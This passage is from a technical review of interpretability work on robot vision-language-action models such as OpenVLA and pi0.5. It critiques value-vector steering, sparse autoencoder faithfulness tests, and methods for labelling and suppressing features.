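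Häon and colleagues then compared pi0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID. Action tokens had the largest rises and falls in frequency in the lists. They also became more specialized, with less general coverage across the value vectors. Most of the visible change therefore concerns how the model expresses movement, which is reasonable for a model adapting to one particular kind of robot.

Häon and colleagues also found a smaller change in the words. They counted how many value vectors had each of the 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's written instructions among their top 100 entries, before and after fine-tuning. Most of these tokens became more common, by a factor of 1.2 on average. The mean z-score was 1.0, where 0 means no change. A single token would need a score of about 2 to stand out from chance, but a mean of 1.0 over 200 tokens is hard to attribute to chance unless their counts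 rise and fall together. They suggest that reading the instructions helps to keep these words in the value vectors, although the model is trained to output only action tokens. A useful check would be to repeat the count for 200 common words that do not occur in the instructions. If those also became more common, the instructions would have little to do with the increase.

### Fast and slow in simulation

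In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on tasks from LIBERO-Long and measured how far the gripper moved from one step to the next. On average, it moved 27.73% farther when they steered with clusters for "fast" than with clusters for "slow".

The effect sizes (the difference divided by the spread of the measurements) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419. If both sets of movements follow bell curves of the same width, an effect size of 1.419 means that a random step under "fast" is longer than a random step under "slow" about 84% of the time. At −0.091 the figure is 47%, so in at least one comparison the "fast" cluster moved the arm very slightly less than the "slow" one. The project page's claim that fast clusters "consistently" lead to larger displacement is therefore a bit too strong.

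The 27.73% figure compares two interventions with each other. It could be the same if the "fast" cluster had no effect and the "slow" cluster cut the movement by 22%, or if both clusters slowed the arm down, one more than the other.

More seriously, the simulation results include no random-direction control. Setting any ten or forty neurons to a large constant disturbs the model, and two arbitrary clusters will rarely disturb it equally. One of them will move the arm farther than the other, and half the time it will be the one that a researcher happened to call "fast". Häon and colleagues do have more than one comparison, and most of them go the expected way. But clusters of 10, 20 and 40 neighbours around the same word may share many neurons, so these comparisons are not independent. A better test would draw many pairs of random clusters of the same size, set them to the same constant and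 count how often the gap reaches 27.73%. (Their later trials on a physical UR5 arm did include random vectors.)

Häon and colleagues also don't report success rates, and step length alone can't distinguish a robot that works briskly from one that swings its arm about without grasping anything. Slow movement can be a sign of damage to the model. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with slightly inaccurate copies, and many rollouts failed. Typically the commands shrank to almost nothing and stayed there, because once the arm stops moving, the model receives the same image again and computes the same command. If a "slow" cluster damages the model a little more than a "fast" one, the step lengths would differ as Häon and colleagues report, with no concept of speed involved. Success rates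 for both clusters would help to separate the two explanations, since a stalled robot doesn't finish its task.

### Up, early and late

In the other simulation experiment, Häon and colleagues tested where in the network to intervene. They split OpenVLA's value vectors into early and late halves of 176,128 each, and clustered the vectors separately for each half and for all layers together. They then switched on the "up" cluster from each. The mean displacement was 0.007 with early layers, 0.086 with late layers and 0.098 with all layers.

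Häon and colleagues measured this displacement along the Y axis, but in LIBERO the vertical axis is z, and y runs sideways across the table. Buurmeijer and colleagues, who steer pi0 and pi0-FAST on the same benchmark, list the vertical displacement command as Δz. The simulator sets this convention, so it also applies to OpenVLA. If Häon and colleagues took their values from the simulator's y coordinate, their experiment showed that the "up" cluster pushed the arm sideways, and it contains no evidence about height. They may instead have written "Y" for the vertical, as is usual in computer graphics, in which case the numbers do measure height. The published figures are compatible with both readings, and the displacements along all three axes would show which is right.

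Under either reading, the late cluster moved the arm about twelve times as far as the early one. A vector from an early layer passes through many more layers, which may cancel or dilute it. The early cluster may also have the wrong label, because translation into words is less reliable at that depth.

The comparison between late layers and all layers is much less informative than it seems. Häon and colleagues list the numbers of the ten vectors in the "up" cluster that they found by searching the full model. Nine of the ten are above 176,128, which means those vectors come from the late half. At this cluster size, the two conditions probably used nearly the same neurons, so 0.086 and 0.098 are close to being two results from the same experiment. This difference is not enough to support the project page's claim that clusters from all layers "consistently produce stronger motion effects".

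Other groups have since used value vectors as a baseline, with mixed results. In LIBERO, for example, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that steering pi0.5 with value vectors kept the arm below a height limit in about 74% of rollouts but never lifted it above a minimum height.

### Why the method stops at the action expert

The method depends on the product u_t · w_i, which needs a row u_t for every word. The action expert of pi0 has no vocabulary, so it has no such rows. The backbone's rows can't be used instead because their length doesn't match that of the expert's value vectors. Even if the lengths matched, the products would be meaningless, because the expert never learned to represent anything in terms of words.

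The expert does have a final linear map, M, from activations to velocities. Multiplying M by a value vector from the expert's last layer gives the change in velocity that the neuron causes for one future command. This changes the flow-matching steps in a simple way. If the neuron's coefficient stays at α throughout, it adds α M w_i to the velocity at each of the ten steps, and each step counts for a tenth, so the finished command shifts by about

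10 · 0.1 · α M w_i = α M w_i

This ignores how the expert reacts to the noise it has already altered, and neurons in earlier layers affect the output even less directly. Still, one could label the expert's neurons, at least those near the output, by the movement they add.

Such labels would express less than words, however. Adding a fixed shift to every command can push a joint slightly in one direction, but it can't represent "fast". A fast arm moves farther in whichever direction it was already going, whereas a fixed shift speeds up some movements and slows down their opposites. "Careful" is even harder to represent as a shift in joint commands. Value vectors were appealing because the vocabulary already had words for such concepts, and the expert has nothing comparable.

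Jin and colleagues argue more generally that translation into words does not carry over to robot models, because actions belong to a control space and not to the language vocabulary. This is too broad for OpenVLA and pi0-FAST, whose action tokens are vocabulary entries and appear in the word lists. It is right for the action expert, and also in the sense that no one can tell from a word list what the arm will do.

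The value vectors in the backbones of pi0 and pi0.5 can be labelled, but they affect the arm only through the action expert's attention. Neurons in the backbone's last layer therefore act too late to affect the movement. In pi0-FAST, Häon and colleagues found the largest share of action tokens in this layer, where a neuron's contribution to the output is also most direct. Applying the method to pi0.5 thus means losing the layer with the most reliable word lists. Jin and colleagues tried the method on the backbone of a fine-tuned pi0.5 and found that the effects of steering towards a colour overlapped with those of steering along random vectors.

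## Training a sparse autoencoder on a robot policy

Unlike the value-vector method, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a vocabulary, so researchers can also use it on an action expert. It is a small, separate network that learns its own set of directions from recorded activations. Researchers label a direction by looking at what the robot is doing when that direction is active. Before labeling, they need to check that the directions capture what the robot model uses, and several autoencoders with excellent reconstruction scores have failed this check.

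### Why one neuron mixes several quantities

An activation in pi0.5's action expert has 1,024 numbers, but usually no single number tracks a quantity such as the height of the arm or the state of the gripper. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute this to superposition. A model represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over several numbers, and each number mixes parts of several quantities.

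This works because only a few quantities matter at any moment. An activation with just two numbers can represent three quantities if only one is present at a time. Each quantity has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two, and the activation's direction shows which quantity is present. With a thousand numbers there is room for many thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, and several can be active at once with little interference.

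A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary, which usually has four or eight times as many entries as the activation has numbers.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Grant and colleagues use this form:

z = TopK(W(h − b))
ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Here h is the activation, b is a learned offset, and W is a matrix whose rows are the unit-length directions of the dictionary entries. The encoder takes the inner product of h − b with each row. TopK keeps the 64 largest results and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each row by its number in the code and adds up the results to get the reconstruction ĥ.

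For a small example, take an activation with three numbers, a dictionary with four entries, an offset of zero, and a TopK rule that keeps two:

d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0)
d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
d₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Suppose that d₁ stands for height and d₂ for a closing gripper. For the activation h = (0.4, 2.2, 0.1), the four inner products are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.32. TopK keeps the first two, and the decoder computes

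ĥ = 2.0 d₁ + 1.0 d₂ = (0.4, 2.2, 0)

The first number of h is only 0.4 because height contributes 1.2 and the gripper contributes −0.8. Someone looking at that neuron alone would think it was barely active, but both quantities are clear in the code.

The reconstruction misses the 0.1 in the third position but still recovers 99.8% of the activation's squared length. If a later layer uses the third number to determine when the robot lets go of the bowl, though, the reconstruction is useless for that purpose.

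Training minimizes the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) · ‖(h − ĥ) − Wᵀ TopK₅₁₂(z_dead)‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. It gives no training signal to dead entries, which are never among the top 64, so the second term trains the 512 strongest of them to reconstruct what the active entries missed. Neither term uses information about tasks, concepts or success.

Jin and colleagues apply the TopK rule to a whole batch, so a complicated activation can use more than 64 entries and a simple one fewer. Ahmed and colleagues replace TopK with a penalty on the total strength of all active entries, and a heavier penalty leaves fewer of them active. Both groups also train separate weights for the encoder and the decoder. Grant and colleagues use one matrix for both, which causes errors when the directions of two active entries overlap. In the example, h = 2d₁ + d₄ would give inner products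 of 2.36 and 1.72 instead of 2 and 1, because the encoder counts the shared part twice.

### Putting the copy back into the robot

The faithfulness test checks whether the autoencoder's code preserves the information the policy needs to complete its tasks. The researcher replaces the activation h at one layer with its reconstruction ĥ on every forward pass, runs the policy in simulation, and compares its success rate with that of the unmodified model. The test is strict because the replacement removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct from the input to the later layers.

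Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders on five models, each on about 500,000 activations. Besides pi0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, they used SmolVLA (450 million parameters), X-VLA (about 900 million) and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 (three billion). The last three generate movement by flow matching, as pi0.5 does. The table shows success rates on LIBERO, averaged over the layers they tested.

| Model | Untouched | One code per token | One code for the average | Per token, with similarity loss |
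|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 (expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action network) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

Even with one code per token, pi0.5's success rate drops by almost nine points. This is probably a property of these particular autoencoders. Jin and colleagues ran the same test on pi0.5 and kept at least 95% success at every layer they tried, in both the backbone and the expert, against about 96.5% without the autoencoder. Grant and colleagues also varied the number of active entries at two expert layers. Summing their results over the four suites gives 45% success with 32 active entries and 85% with 128, against 86 to 88% for the untouched model. A code with 128 active entries is therefore more faithful than one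 with 32, but harder to interpret.

Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries for pi0.5 that have only as many entries as the activation has dimensions. These dictionaries reconstruct the activation very well, but they cannot give separate directions to more quantities than the layer has dimensions, and that ability was the reason for using an autoencoder.

### Averaging over the chunk

The expert of pi0.5 computes a separate activation for each of its fifty slots, one per future command, and the robot needs all fifty vectors. Averaging them and training the autoencoder on one vector per chunk makes the data fifty times smaller and the codes easier to read. But when the averaged reconstruction replaced the activations in all fifty slots, success on pi0.5 fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. An early version of the paper reported that such autoencoders explained more than 95% of the variance, but they learn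 to reconstruct only the average.

Grant and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost phase information. Within one chunk, the arm may approach a bowl, close the gripper and start to lift. If every slot has the same activation, the later layers can hardly distinguish the command for approaching from the one for lifting. Averaging mixes even more in OpenVLA-OFT, because its 56 positions represent seven action dimensions at eight time steps. The average therefore also combines the position for upward movement with the one for the gripper.

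Flow matching adds a problem that has nothing to do with phases. Each slot p starts from its own random noise ε_p, and the ten steps add up to

A_p = ε_p + 0.1 · (v₁ + … + v₁₀)

The velocities have to cancel the noise ε_p to produce a clean command. After the researcher overwrites all slots with one vector, later layers have no information about which noise was in which slot, so the noise stays in the finished command at full strength. Grant and colleagues had a version of this problem when they replayed recorded activations on a physical arm, and they solved it by reusing the recorded noise. OpenVLA-OFT also collapses, although it has no noise, so noise can't be the only cause, but it may account for much of the damage in pi0.5.

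By this argument, averaging should also break X-VLA and GR00T, but the table shows 80.4% and 82.6%. The main text of the November 2026 version says all averaged results come from full replacement, but an appendix contradicts this. At single matched settings, full replacement gave 3.3% on X-VLA, 2.0% on GR00T and 0.0% on OpenVLA-OFT, while writing the reconstruction back as a residual gave 100.0%, 82.0% and 73.3%. The high figures in the table therefore probably come from residual write-back, although results at one layer could also differ greatly from the average over all layers.

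Residual write-back adds a correction to the original activation and leaves the rest in place. Grant and colleagues remark that the choice of write-back makes no difference without averaging, and a formula that fits this is

h_p ← h_p + (ĥ_mean − h_mean)

where h_mean is the average over the slots and ĥ_mean its reconstruction. Every slot keeps its own difference from the average, including its noise. The test then only checks how well the autoencoder copies the average, which is much easier to pass. Success under this test is no evidence that the slots of X-VLA are interchangeable. No residual result exists for pi0.5, where the formula would probably rescue averaging too.

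SmolVLA was also insensitive to the copy partly because of where it was inserted. SmolVLA's software bypasses the usual layer function, so Grant and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward layer's output, and the information earlier layers had stored at each token position passed through unchanged. The feed-forward output does matter, since a copy trained with the similarity loss halved SmolVLA's success when inserted at the same place.

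A further experiment on X-VLA and GR00T shows a harm from averaging that does not appear in the table's success rates. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added to the activations the difference that the true instruction would have made. At X-VLA's first layer, the robot completed the chosen task in 50 of 90 attempts. It succeeded in 54 when the difference first passed through a per-token autoencoder, but in only 2 when it passed through an averaged one, about as many as with a random vector (3). Averaging the difference over the words without any autoencoder reduced successes to 14. The instruction is apparently encoded word by word, even in models whose movement seemed to withstand averaging.

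The paper's conclusion has changed accordingly. Its early workshop abstract called per-token processing essential, but the latest version recommends choosing the method for each model. Given the write-back problem, per-token processing looks like the safer default. The release page for X-VLA on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists the per-token autoencoders as the primary ones, although the table favours averaging for this model.

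### Codes that change too little over time

A robot's situation changes gradually, so one might expect a good code to change gradually too. Grant and colleagues tested this with a recipe from language models, which adds a second term to the loss:

L = reconstruction error + α · contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is low when a slot's codes at two consecutive time steps are much closer in direction to each other than to codes from elsewhere in the training batch. Autoencoders trained with this loss gave lower success rates than plain per-token autoencoders on all five models. On pi0.5, the drop was largest in the Long suite, where the success rate was 46.7%, compared with 70.3% for the plain version and 86.0% for the untouched model.

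To find the cause, they compared codes at consecutive steps in one layer. Without the contrastive loss, the codes already had a cosine similarity of 0.857 (1 means the same direction) and mostly used the same entries. Training could therefore lower the contrastive loss only by making the strengths of those entries more alike, which raised the similarity to 0.997. This removed the small changes between steps that show how far the movement has progressed. Removing them barely affects the reconstruction score because they are a small part of the variance.

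This explanation fits pi0.5, X-VLA and GR00T, where the reconstruction stayed good. In OpenVLA-OFT the reconstruction was poor, with a similarity of only 0.717 and almost five times the error of the plain autoencoder. Grant and colleagues attribute this to too little training data. They also tried only α = 1, and a weaker contrastive term might do less harm.

### Small errors and discrete action tokens

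The original OpenVLA did worst of all. When Grant and colleagues inserted the reconstruction, success fell to 0% at every layer except the last, although the autoencoders explained 87 to 96% of the variance. Jin and colleagues got similar results. Their OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of attempts without the reconstruction. Inserting it reduced success to 0.0% at layers 0 and 16, 0.2% at layer 24, and 34.8% at layer 31, the last, although the autoencoder at layer 16 explained 99.9% of the variance.

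Both groups blame the action tokens. OpenVLA picks the highest-scoring of 256 bins, so a small error in the activation can change which bin it picks. The new bin may be far from the original, because each bin has its own score and the second-highest need not belong to a neighbour. A move to a neighbouring bin would be harmless, since it would shift the command by only 1/256 of its range. OpenVLA also computes each of the seven tokens from the ones before it, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the command, which then affect the next image the robot sees. In a network that outputs continuous numbers, a small error usually changes the movement only slightly.

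The main evidence is that OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone but continuous outputs, mostly passes the test. The early abstract by Grant and colleagues reported 0% for the other model and 99.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. The latest version still reports 99.2% in an appendix, but OpenVLA-OFT's average over all layers and suites is 80.1%. The gap is still large, though the two models also differ in their training and in how many commands they predict at once.

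The autoencoders may be part of the problem. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, only 3.1% of the 32,768 dictionary entries in Jin and colleagues' autoencoder ever activated. If about a thousand entries can explain 99.9% of the variance, a few very large patterns probably account for most of it, and the small differences that determine the movement contribute little to the loss. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error to both models' activations could separate the two explanations. If OpenVLA failed and OpenVLA-OFT didn't, the action tokens would be the cause.

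The 0% result also applies only to replacing the whole activation. Ahmed and colleagues set single dictionary entries to a fixed strength at layer 20 of the original OpenVLA, and the arm moved in the intended direction for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. They measured the direction of the steps, not whether the robot completed its task, but the result shows that discrete tokens don't rule out steering with an autoencoder.

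### Choosing a layer, a token position and a write-back method

The layer should be chosen using rollouts, as Jin and colleagues do, because a robot can fail every time even when the reconstruction score is 99.9%. Rollouts can also mislead if the reconstruction has no way to affect the arm. On pi0.5's backbone, Grant and colleagues found that averaged codes failed completely in layers 0 to 12 but kept 60 to 85% success in layers 14 to 17, and they infer that late activations vary little between tokens. Jin and colleagues leave out layer 17, the last, because its output never reaches the action expert, so even a bad reconstruction would pass there. A reconstruction at layer 16 can influence only what the expert reads from layer 17, so its good result may also be due to its limited influence on the arm.

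Which token positions to train on depends on what one wants to find. For the timing of a movement, the action expert's slots are the natural choice, but an autoencoder that reconstructs them accurately must also encode each slot's random noise, so some of its features may not correspond to anything in the scene. Goals are easier to find in the words of the instruction. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on the image tokens, which suits its comparison of successful rollouts with ones that fail because the model misjudges the state of the scene. Ahmed and colleagues use one dictionary for all positions. Most of these are image patches, so the dictionary has to be several times larger than the activation vector to leave entries for words and actions.

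For steering, both Grant and colleagues and Jin and colleagues write back only the change they make to the code:

h ← h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder, z the original code and z′ the edited one. Doubling the second entry in the small example turns (0.4, 2.2, 0.1) into (−0.4, 2.8, 0.1). The 0.1 that the dictionary missed is still there, whereas full replacement would delete it. If z′ equals z, nothing changes, so this method does no harm by itself even with a poor autoencoder. For the same reason it can't reveal a poor one, and the strict test is still necessary. Multiplying an entry also has no effect when its strength is zero, so to introduce a concept that is absent at the moment, one has to add to the code.

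Grant and colleagues have published their autoencoders as Action Atlas, with 79 named concepts, per-episode data from their rollouts and a website for browsing the features. The X-VLA part contains 96 autoencoders and links to 56,335 videos of rollouts in which they switched off a concept's features. The licence allows reuse with attribution. Someone with a different robot will still have to train new autoencoders. At X-VLA's first layer, an autoencoder trained on LIBERO explains 99% of the variance on LIBERO but only 34% in a simulation of another robot arm. By the middle layers, the LIBERO autoencoders do no better in that simulation than predicting the average activation.

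## What sparse features stand for and what changing them does

A trained sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled directions, called features. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers can look at when it is active, then change it and watch the robot's arm. Both steps can mislead, because a feature that is active during every grasp may actually track how far along the episode is, and a change that moves the arm may do so only by disrupting the model.

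### Features that recur and features tied to one demonstration

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sorted the features of pi0.5 and OpenVLA into general features, which are active across many tasks and scenes, and memorised features, which belong to a particular episode or scene. They averaged the activations over all tokens at each time step, which gave each feature a single strength per step that they could plot next to the camera images.

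The sorting relies on four statistics. The onset count o is the number of times a feature switches on per episode, counting only episodes in which it is active. Episode coverage c is the share of episodes in which it is active. The other two are its average strength a and its relative run length r, the share of an episode for which it stays on. A typical memorised feature switches on once, stays on for most of one episode and is inactive the rest of the time. A general feature switches on in short bursts, at the same kind of moment in many episodes.

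Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general, and fitted a logistic regression to the labels. For LIBERO it came out as

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 o + 1.80 c + 0.52 a − 0.36 r)

This formula classified all 30 features correctly when the researchers held out each one in turn. A second formula, for DROID, classified 29 of 30 correctly and gives much more weight to coverage. The researchers then applied the formulas to every feature that was ever active in four backbone layers of pi0.5 and five layers of OpenVLA.

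| Model and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| pi0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

These shares depend heavily on the formula. If a feature switches on exactly once in every LIBERO episode, o and c are both 1 and the sum is −0.51 before the two small terms. That gives a probability of 0.38, so the feature counts as memorised unless its average strength is close to 1. Swann and colleagues describe one such LIBERO feature, which is active in the first 20 steps of 73% of all episodes, whatever the task, and apparently stands for the arm's starting position. Its average strength is 0.04 and its probability is 0.27. A DROID feature for grasping metal, glass, paper and plastic lids is also classed as memorised because few episodes involve a lid. Swann and colleagues conclude that the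 method underestimates the number of general features, and for LIBERO the formula practically rules out counting anything that happens once per episode as general.

The difference between LIBERO and DROID is also hard to interpret because each dataset has its own formula for classifying features as general or memorised. A feature that activates once, briefly, in 60% of episodes is general by the DROID formula but memorised by the LIBERO one. But high coverage is harder to reach in DROID, whose sample has 1,545 different tasks, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. In the OpenVLA row, the recordings come from LIBERO-Goal, supposedly to match the model's fine-tuning, but the appendix names a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial.

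A memorised feature can still be easy to interpret. Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features, both memorised and general, and found that 95 matched a recognisable event or visual state. The general features are more interesting for steering. In layer 5 of pi0.5's backbone, one feature activates at each grasp and each placement, twice when the robot moves one object and four times when it moves two. Another is active while the arm carries the object and grows stronger as the arm nears the goal. A third activates when the open gripper is above the object it is about to pick up.

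### Adding a feature while the robot runs

To steer, Swann and colleagues take the feature's direction v, a vector of length one, and add it to the activation of every token:

h ← h + αv

Steering keeps the original activation, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and adds the same amount to it whether or not the feature is active at that moment. Steering began at the tenth time step of each simulated episode and continued to the end.

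When the model was steered with the feature for hovering above an object, the arm approached the right object in three different tasks and stayed above it without picking it up. When it was steered with the carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp in three tasks and went straight to the goal, once pushing the basket aside. The second result is more convincing because a model that is merely disturbed might well stall above an object, but it is less likely to travel to the correct destination with nothing in the gripper.

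Swann and colleagues report neither success counts for these runs nor matching runs with a random direction. To compare layers, they added randomly chosen features at a strength of 300. The arm moved in those runs too, and it moved most when they added features in the first layer of the action expert. They acknowledge as a limitation that adding many features with a clear activation pattern had weak or unpredictable effects. They also report no runs with a feature removed. Adding a feature shows that the model can respond to that direction, but the model may not need it for its ordinary work.

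### Matching features to events

Jin and colleagues start by compressing the gripper's path into the smallest set of points, called keyframes, such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. Keyframes fall where the arm changes direction, and a rollout has between four and seven of them on average. Because the method uses only the gripper's position, the keyframes do not depend on the autoencoder.

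Jin and colleagues then group the keyframes of one task into events. They describe each keyframe by the camera images around it, the state of the gripper and the time elapsed in the episode, and merge keyframes with similar descriptions. Position alone is not enough to distinguish events, because a grasp and a release can happen at nearly the same spot. They discard any group that occurs in less than half of the task's rollouts, which left 36 of 48 groups for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial. A vision-language model then labeled each group with a short phrase and a phase, such as approach, grasp, transport or release. These labels help people read the results and do not affect the scores.

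The method matches a feature to an event by taking the feature's strength in a short window around each keyframe, subtracting the window's average, and comparing the remainder with three shapes: a spike, a step up and a step down. A feature that stands for a closed gripper should step up at the grasp and down at the release. Without the subtraction, a feature that is strong all the time would score well at every event. The method misses events that don't change the arm's path, such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper.

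Each feature thus gets a score for each event, which links it to a phase of the task. This takes no manual work per feature, unlike the inspection by Swann and colleagues. These labels are weaker, though, because a feature whose activation rises at the release may stand for the open gripper, the plate filling the picture or the end of the task. Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

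### Suppressing features in OpenVLA and pi0.5

To test causality, they set one feature's strength to zero and add only the resulting change back to the model's activations. They chose features by event score, by average strength near events, by average strength over the whole task, or at random. The table shows LIBERO success rates, averaged over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for pi0.5.

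| Where | No edit | Best event score | Strong near events | Strong throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| pi0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| pi0.5 expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| pi0.5 expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA the event score clearly picks out features that matter. Three of the five features caused nearly all of the drop, so each must have accounted for about 30 points. The features with the best event scores had only a 5% overlap with the strongest features, so a feature's average strength is a poor guide to its importance in this model.

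Suppressing a single feature in the pi0.5 backbone lowered success by at most 2.8 points at any of the four layers tested, apparently because the action expert's other inputs can make up for the missing feature. In the action expert, suppressing almost any feature that ranked high on one of the three scores stopped the robot from completing its tasks, while suppressing randomly chosen features lowered success by 0.7 to 23.4 points. The researchers interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features stand for particular events. Suppressing a feature chosen for one task also harmed performance on other tasks about as much.

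The autoencoder itself may explain part of the collapse. At layer 5 of the expert, only about 150 of the 1,024 dictionary entries were ever active, with 64 active at a time, so one strong entry probably accounts for a large share of the activation. Ahmed and colleagues found that on their physical robot, an offset common to all pi0.5 activations made up 88 to 95% of the length of each one. If Jin and colleagues' strongest entries encode part of such an offset, zeroing one moves the activation far outside its usual range, whatever the entry stands for. Ahmed and colleagues subtracted the offset before training their autoencoder. Repeating the suppression test with an autoencoder trained that way would show how much of the collapse remains.

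The overall success rate is also a coarse test of whether a feature belongs to one phase of a task. If a feature represents the release, suppressing it should spoil the release but leave the grasp intact, and a success rate doesn't show which phase failed.

Weaker edits were more useful. Jin and colleagues multiplied the strength of single features in layer 5 of the expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. At 1.5 times normal strength, one feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm on one task and another raised it by 7.2 cm on a second task. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second. These two features were the best of twelve, six per task, and the first had been chosen at random, so the event score evidently doesn't identify the features that control the lift. When the researchers reduced a feature's strength in small steps, success fell from normal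 to zero within a narrow range of strengths, which leaves little room for error on a real arm.

### A gripper steered with a dictionary trained on text

*Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper by Khan, Boskov and colleagues, uses a published autoencoder trained only on text instead of training a new one on robot data. The autoencoder was made for layer 25 of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the language model inside their robot model. If its features still work in the robot model, some of the language model's directions have survived robot training and come to influence movement.

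Khan and colleagues recorded pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, encoded both, and averaged the differences between the codes. Features that were rarely active, or active in both scenes, dropped out. At run time they added a multiple of this average difference to the code at the last action token, decoded the result and replaced the original activation with it. In a simulated task of placing a carrot on a plate, this kept the gripper open for longer. Feature 4909 dominated the difference, but other features shifted along with it, which they regard as the main obstacle to precise steering.

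Unlike the other edits, this one replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which makes the result hard to interpret. Everything the dictionary misses is lost, and a dictionary trained on text probably misses more in a robot model than in the model it came from. Inserting reconstructions alone stalled OpenVLA, even when the autoencoders were trained on its own activations. A run with the edit set to zero would separate the effect of steering from that of reconstruction, because the activation would still pass through the dictionary. Khan and colleagues compare the steered robot only with an untouched one, and they report no test with a random direction. Time spent with the gripper open measures the edit's influence but not control of the task, since a gripper that stays open can't carry a carrot.

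### Testing the names on new episodes

People who name a feature by looking at the moments when it fires most strongly will usually find something those moments have in common. Ahmed and colleagues tried to make naming stricter with a method called MIND, which fixes the list of concepts beforehand. Some concepts describe a state, such as the bowl being in the gripper, and others describe a decision, such as closing the gripper next. A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on episodes that were not used to choose it.

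The tests on OpenVLA included a task the method had never seen. The names given to features still applied on that task, whereas single neurons, raw activation entries, random directions and the dictionary of an untrained copy of the model yielded no names. The result for the untrained copy shows that the names depend on what OpenVLA learned and not just on regularities in the images. The tests on pi0.5 used new arrangements of the same tasks. There, the dictionaries covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw activation entries.

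The 5% threshold is lenient, however. A feature named "bowl grasped" may be inactive during 95% of grasps, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the model has not registered a grasp.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute the finding that most features are memorised. They attribute it to averaging over tokens and naming features by inspection, and argue that autoencoders trained on every token separately yield many general features. Their own OpenVLA results don't support this very well. Only 28 to 59 of the 16,384 features in each dictionary kept their names at unseen starting positions. That is less than half a percent, about the same as the share of general features Swann and colleagues found in OpenVLA. The two counts measure different things, and a feature without a name may stand for something that isn't on the list, but the claim that most OpenVLA features are general has no direct support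 yet. Swann and colleagues also tried separate tokens, with each camera image reduced to a single vector, and found fewer than ten general features per layer.

### The object or its usual place

LIBERO's objects mostly stand in the same places, so a feature that fires whenever the basket is in view could be responding only to one corner of the picture. Ahmed and colleagues tested this for pi0.5 in scenes where they moved the objects by up to 12 or 13 cm and turned them by up to 45 degrees. They used the simulator to identify the object in each patch of the picture. The basket was in 92% of the patches where the feature named after it fired. A guess based only on the patch's position was right in 9%. For the robot's arm, the figures were 92% and 4%.

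These features follow the object, at least over such distances. Every LIBERO basket looks alike, so the features may be responding to colour or texture. The test covers only what the features represent, and the steering runs by Ahmed and colleagues involve movements, so it remains unknown whether changing an object feature would send the arm somewhere else.

This test doesn't apply to features from averaged activations, because the average no longer contains separate patches. The evidence for these features is more mixed. One of Swann and colleagues' DROID features is strongest when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office and weaker at chess boards elsewhere, so it seems to combine the object with the room. LIBERO has only about 20 visual scenes for its 40 tasks, so a feature that is active in many episodes may follow a scene that several tasks share.

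### Random seeds and training data

Autoencoder training starts from random numbers, so a feature that appears with one seed but not another is probably an artefact. Ahmed and colleagues found that two OpenVLA dictionaries from different seeds share 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% under the same name. Swann and colleagues trained seven autoencoders for pi0.5 and showed that the strongest features of one episode recur with similar timing. Both checks concern the most prominent features and don't establish how stable the rest are.

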